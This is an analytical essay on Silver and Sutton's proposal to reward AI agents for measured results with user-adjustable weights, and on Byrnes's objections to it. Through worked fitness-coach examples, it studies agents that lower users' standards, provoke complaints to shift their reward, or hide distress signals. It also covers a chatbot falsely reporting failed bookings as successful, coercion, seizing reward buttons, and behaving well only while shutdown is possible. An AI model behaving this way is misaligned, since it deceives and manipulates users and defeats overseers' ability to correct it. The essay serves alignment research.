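In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on experts' scores of its plans can't discover strategies that those experts underestimate. They call such scores "human prejudgement" because the experts give them before anyone has seen the results. They would rather reward the agent for measured results, such as a student's exam marks, the strength of a new material or, for a health assistant, the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

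These agents would keep learning for months or years, and would do harm in the short term when this leads to better results later. A good training plan requires this patience, but so did the coach's scheme of two bad weeks followed by easy ones.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to work on such agents. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion.

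### Measured results and an adjustable reward

No single measurement covers everything that users might ask for, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and puts out one number. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum,

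$$R_w = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots,$$

where each $x$ is a measurement and each $w$ is its weight. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and her reports adjust the weights. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, with user feedback as the goal at the top and measured signals as the goal below. Since most of the reward comes from sensors, a few reports from the user could guide a great deal of learning.

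Silver and Sutton expect a reward that users can correct to make agents safer in some ways. An agent could notice that its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change it. People could also correct a bad reward step by step. For example, if an agent was maximizing the number of paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set each other goals and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They add that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

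Basing the reward on measured results does protect users against some deception. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments earned high ratings by claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. If its reward had depended on whether the user got on the train, the claim would have earned it nothing.

But a measured result can still depend on the user's state of mind. The signals Silver and Sutton suggest include a user's reports of how a cake tasted or how tired the user feels after exercise, as well as likes, visits and sales. An agent can get better results on all of these signals by changing the people they come from.

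### Feedback as the agent's objective

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one may view user feedback as a single reward function that is the agent's overall objective. The agent would then construct a second reward from measured signals to maximize the first. If the fitness coach works this way, its objective is the user's satisfaction, and her steps and sleep matter only as far as they raise it. With satisfaction again scored from 0 to 10, honest plans earn 60 points over ten weeks and lowering her standards earns 80, the same totals as without sensors.

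The user's standards can fall even if the program that writes the plans never receives a rating. Suppose the developer tests two reward functions on separate groups of users for ten weeks. One rewards minutes of hard running, and the coach trained on it writes honest plans. Its users' average satisfaction is 6. The other rewards each completed session. The coach trained on it learns that discouraged users settle for strolls and complete all of them, and its users' average satisfaction is 8. The top level therefore keeps the reward for completed sessions.

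In this case the coach gains nothing from satisfied users, and the developer never intended to discourage anyone. The selection of reward functions produces the unintended behavior, much as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Feedback as a correction

Silver and Sutton's main text also allows a design in which the agent maximizes the measured reward as it stands and a separate process revises the weights. Whether this agent gains by influencing the revisions depends on how training assigns credit to its actions.

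Suppose the current weights reward running, and a coach that keeps the user running earns 6 points a week. If the weights rewarded walking instead, the coach could earn 9 points a week, because people are easier to persuade to walk. It can cause this change by making runs so unpleasant for two weeks that the user complains, which loses it 2 points each week. Under the current weights, a week of walking earns 3 points.

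| How training scores the ten weeks | Running throughout | Two unpleasant weeks, then walking |
|---|---|---|
| Each week by the weights in force that week | 60 | 80 |
| Every week by the present weights | 60 | 32 |

The totals are the same as when the coach lowered her standards to get better ratings, although the reward here doesn't include ratings. Her complaint is sincere, and the process that revises the weights works exactly as its designer intended.

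Silver and Sutton don't say how they would score the weeks after a revision, but an ordinary implementation of their design would probably match the first row of the table. Their agent learns from one long stream of rewards. It may also plan with a model of the world that predicts future rewards and conversations with the user. Such a model could learn that complaints about running come before a change in what is rewarded.

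To get the second row, the developer has to score later weeks with the present weights. This is easier with sensors than with star ratings, because the developer can rescore a log of steps and heart rates, or a prediction of them, with any set of weights.

Scoring by the present weights may still give the coach a reason to keep the user quiet. Suppose a punishing plan earns 8 points a week and a moderate one 6. After three punishing weeks the user's knee hurts and she says so, and the revised weights make the coach send moderate plans for the other seven. By the original weights, the coach earns

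$$3 \times 8 + 7 \times 6 = 66.$$

If the coach gives up one point to tell her in the first week that pain is a sign of progress, she never complains and it earns 79. As with the switch to swimming, only a coach that plans for the revision has a reason to do this. An agent that recognizes distress can either relieve it or suppress the signs of it. The benefit Silver and Sutton hope for depends on which of these the agent's training favours.

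### When complaints stop

Trial and error can correct a reward if the user's wishes stay put while it does so. Suppose a woman wants to train for 6 hours a week, but the weights lead her coach to plan only 2. Each week, her feedback closes a fraction $c$ of the gap by raising the plan, and her getting used to light training closes a fraction $s$ of it by lowering what she wants. The plan and her wishes meet at

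$$\frac{6c + 2s}{c + s}$$

hours a week. If $c = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$, they meet at 5 hours, so the correction has mostly worked. With the two fractions exchanged, they meet at 3.

The gap shrinks by 40% a week in both cases. After ten weeks it is less than two minutes, and she has nothing left to complain about. A developer who watches only her satisfaction can't tell whether the coach has learned her preferences or she has come to want less. This happens even if the coach has no incentive to shape her, and an incentive would probably make $s$ larger.

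The paperclip example is a favourable case for gradual correction because the damage is easy to see and people are unlikely to get used to it. The method looks weaker when the harm is that people come to expect less. A developer could partly compensate by recording what the user wanted at the start and comparing later plans with that record, but this would also flag plans that differ because the user had sensibly changed her mind.

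### Byrnes's objections

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the proposal would fail with a sufficiently capable future agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He is less worried about present chatbots, whose kindness he thinks comes mostly from the human text they learned to imitate.

Byrnes argues that an agent rewarded for its user's steps could attach her tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise by threatening to kill her. If sleep counts too, it could drug her. He thinks adding her feedback to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force her to give good feedback. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent could modify people to show more happiness and less distress. The coach that lowers its user's standards also modifies her, but more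 mildly and without force.

Byrnes also expects such agents to pursue the noticeable events that have regularly come just before reward, more than the reward signal itself. If an agent gets its reward when someone presses a button, it will probably want the button pressed and may seize it, but it won't necessarily open the wall and short the wire behind it. If the reward instead follows a user saying she is satisfied, her saying so is the corresponding event. On this view, an agent could have a strong interest in what its user says even if it has no interest in tampering with its own code.

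He then turns to the adjustable weights. He pictures a hundred measurements and a user with two buttons, "good" and "bad", which determine the weight of each. If every possible set of weights makes a capable agent dangerous, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them. Let $V(w)$ be the value to people of the behaviour that the weights $w$ produce. Adjusting the weights can achieve at most

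$$\max_w V(w),$$

and if this is negative, people would be better off without the agent.

This conclusion follows from its premise, but whether the premise holds depends on what the agent can do. A coach that can only send messages can't force anyone onto a treadmill, and some weightings of the signals in its reward are probably harmless. The network that Silver and Sutton propose would also take the agent's interactions with the user as input, so it might learn to penalize threats, which a sum of steps and heart rates could not do. Byrnes thinks agents would still game a learned reward, but in different ways. He offers to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down, which is a reasonable challenge to people who claim to have a solution, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

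Byrnes has a separate objection to gradual correction. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. He expects this to work for quite a while and then fail abruptly, once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle. Such an agent would behave well for as long as people could switch it off. Earlier warning signs might not help, because developers would train away the misbehaviour they could see and think they had solved the problem. Uesato and colleagues saw a small version of this when their agent learned to move the blocks without setting off the detector.

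Byrnes doesn't seem to have softened his view since. In February 2026 he published a post titled *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

### Correcting agents while they are weak

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a defender of Silver might admit that the sketch is not sufficient, but expect people to be able to work on the problem before agents can do irreparable damage. This fits a podcast that Byrnes quotes, in which Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes replies that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until someone finds it. That is a reason not to count on success, but it doesn't show that people will have too little time to try.

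The argument that agents are too weak to be dangerous is more convincing for agents that escape or resist shutdown than for agents that change their users, because influencing a person takes much less ability. In simulation, a recommender that knew only its counts of posts and clicks learned to polarize users, and a small chatbot from 2024 learned to pick out gullible users. An agent that is still easy to switch off could therefore become good at influencing the people whose complaints are supposed to correct it. But a developer who notices in time can withdraw such an agent, and many of its effects on users will fade.

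Another commenter suggested that an agent will form its values while it is still too weak to coerce anyone, and that it will learn coercion is bad if its early attempts bring bad feedback. Byrnes answers that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, could learn that losing the queen in chess is usually bad and still recognize when to sacrifice it. He expects a powerful learner to explore just as widely.

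Chess may be a poor guide here, since a program can sacrifice its queen in millions of practice games without consequence, while a coach that threatens a customer will probably lose her. Byrnes allows that an agent may deliberately avoid some experiences, as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. What an agent learns early could then last. But these early lessons would protect users better from threats than from discouragement. A threatened user complains at once, whereas a discouraged user lowers her rating by 2 points for two weeks and then gives higher ratings than before.

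In a longer exchange in the comments about commercial pressure, one commenter argued that developers can't build very capable agents without solving much of this problem, because an agent that writes convincing papers with wrong results is of little use. Byrnes replied that developers can easily get around this for a while by giving the user a reward button. She presses it only when she is sure she won't regret it, for example after the money the agent promised has reached her bank account. If she does regret it, the developer can undo what the agent learned from that press. He thinks this would be enough for a profitable agent until the agent can seize the button or brainwash the user. It would not be enough for work such as alignment research, where wrong arguments can convince people for years.

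Waiting until the user is sure protects her from false promises but not from lower standards. The woman who is now content with strolls has no regrets and keeps paying for her coach, so the developer doesn't see a lost sale that might warn it either. If only her rating in week ten counts, the incentive to lower her standards grows, because the two bad weeks no longer reduce the coach's reward. Lowering her standards earns a 9, while honest coaching earns a 6. Asking her several months after the coaching has ended would help more, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions had faded after five to ten months, but the coach would then have to wait most of a year to learn from each user.

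Sutton answered Byrnes on X. Later, at a conference in September 2025, he said that fear of AI "is exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit ...", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Even if he is right about their motives, that has no bearing on whether a particular reward function would lead an agent to manipulate its users.

### Fitting a remedy to the design

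If the agent's objective is user satisfaction, the developer can remove the incentive to shape the user only by changing that objective. She could have the agent treat reports of satisfaction as evidence of what the user wants, but she would need a good model of how people answer after they've been influenced. She could instead use a path-specific objective that holds the user's standards at a reference value, but she would have to estimate how satisfied the user would have been by those standards.

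Decoupled approval works poorly with measured results, because no sensor can record the effects of a plan the user never followed. A short horizon would rule out the ten-week scheme, but it would also stop the agent from learning from distant outcomes, which is the main attraction of the proposal.

Current-reward optimization is well suited to feedback that only corrects the reward, provided that the agent ignores future revisions. However, such an agent won't prepare for changes the user has announced.

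This remedy does not address Byrnes's example of forced exercise, where the coach gains through what the user does and the weights never change. Measured results make such gains more important because many of those results depend on the user's behaviour. A path-specific objective could remove the coach's credit for frightening the user, but if encouragement works through the same feelings, it could also remove the credit for encouraging her.

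An easier option is to bring back some human prejudgement, but only to limit the methods the coach can use. The sensors would measure how well a plan worked, and a trainer would reject plans that rely on threats, false claims or discouragement. She wouldn't have to know the best way to train for a race, so the coach could still discover a routine that no trainer had thought of. She would block some good plans by mistake, and reading every plan would take time. She would also miss some subtle attempts to steer the user, as the filter did in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.
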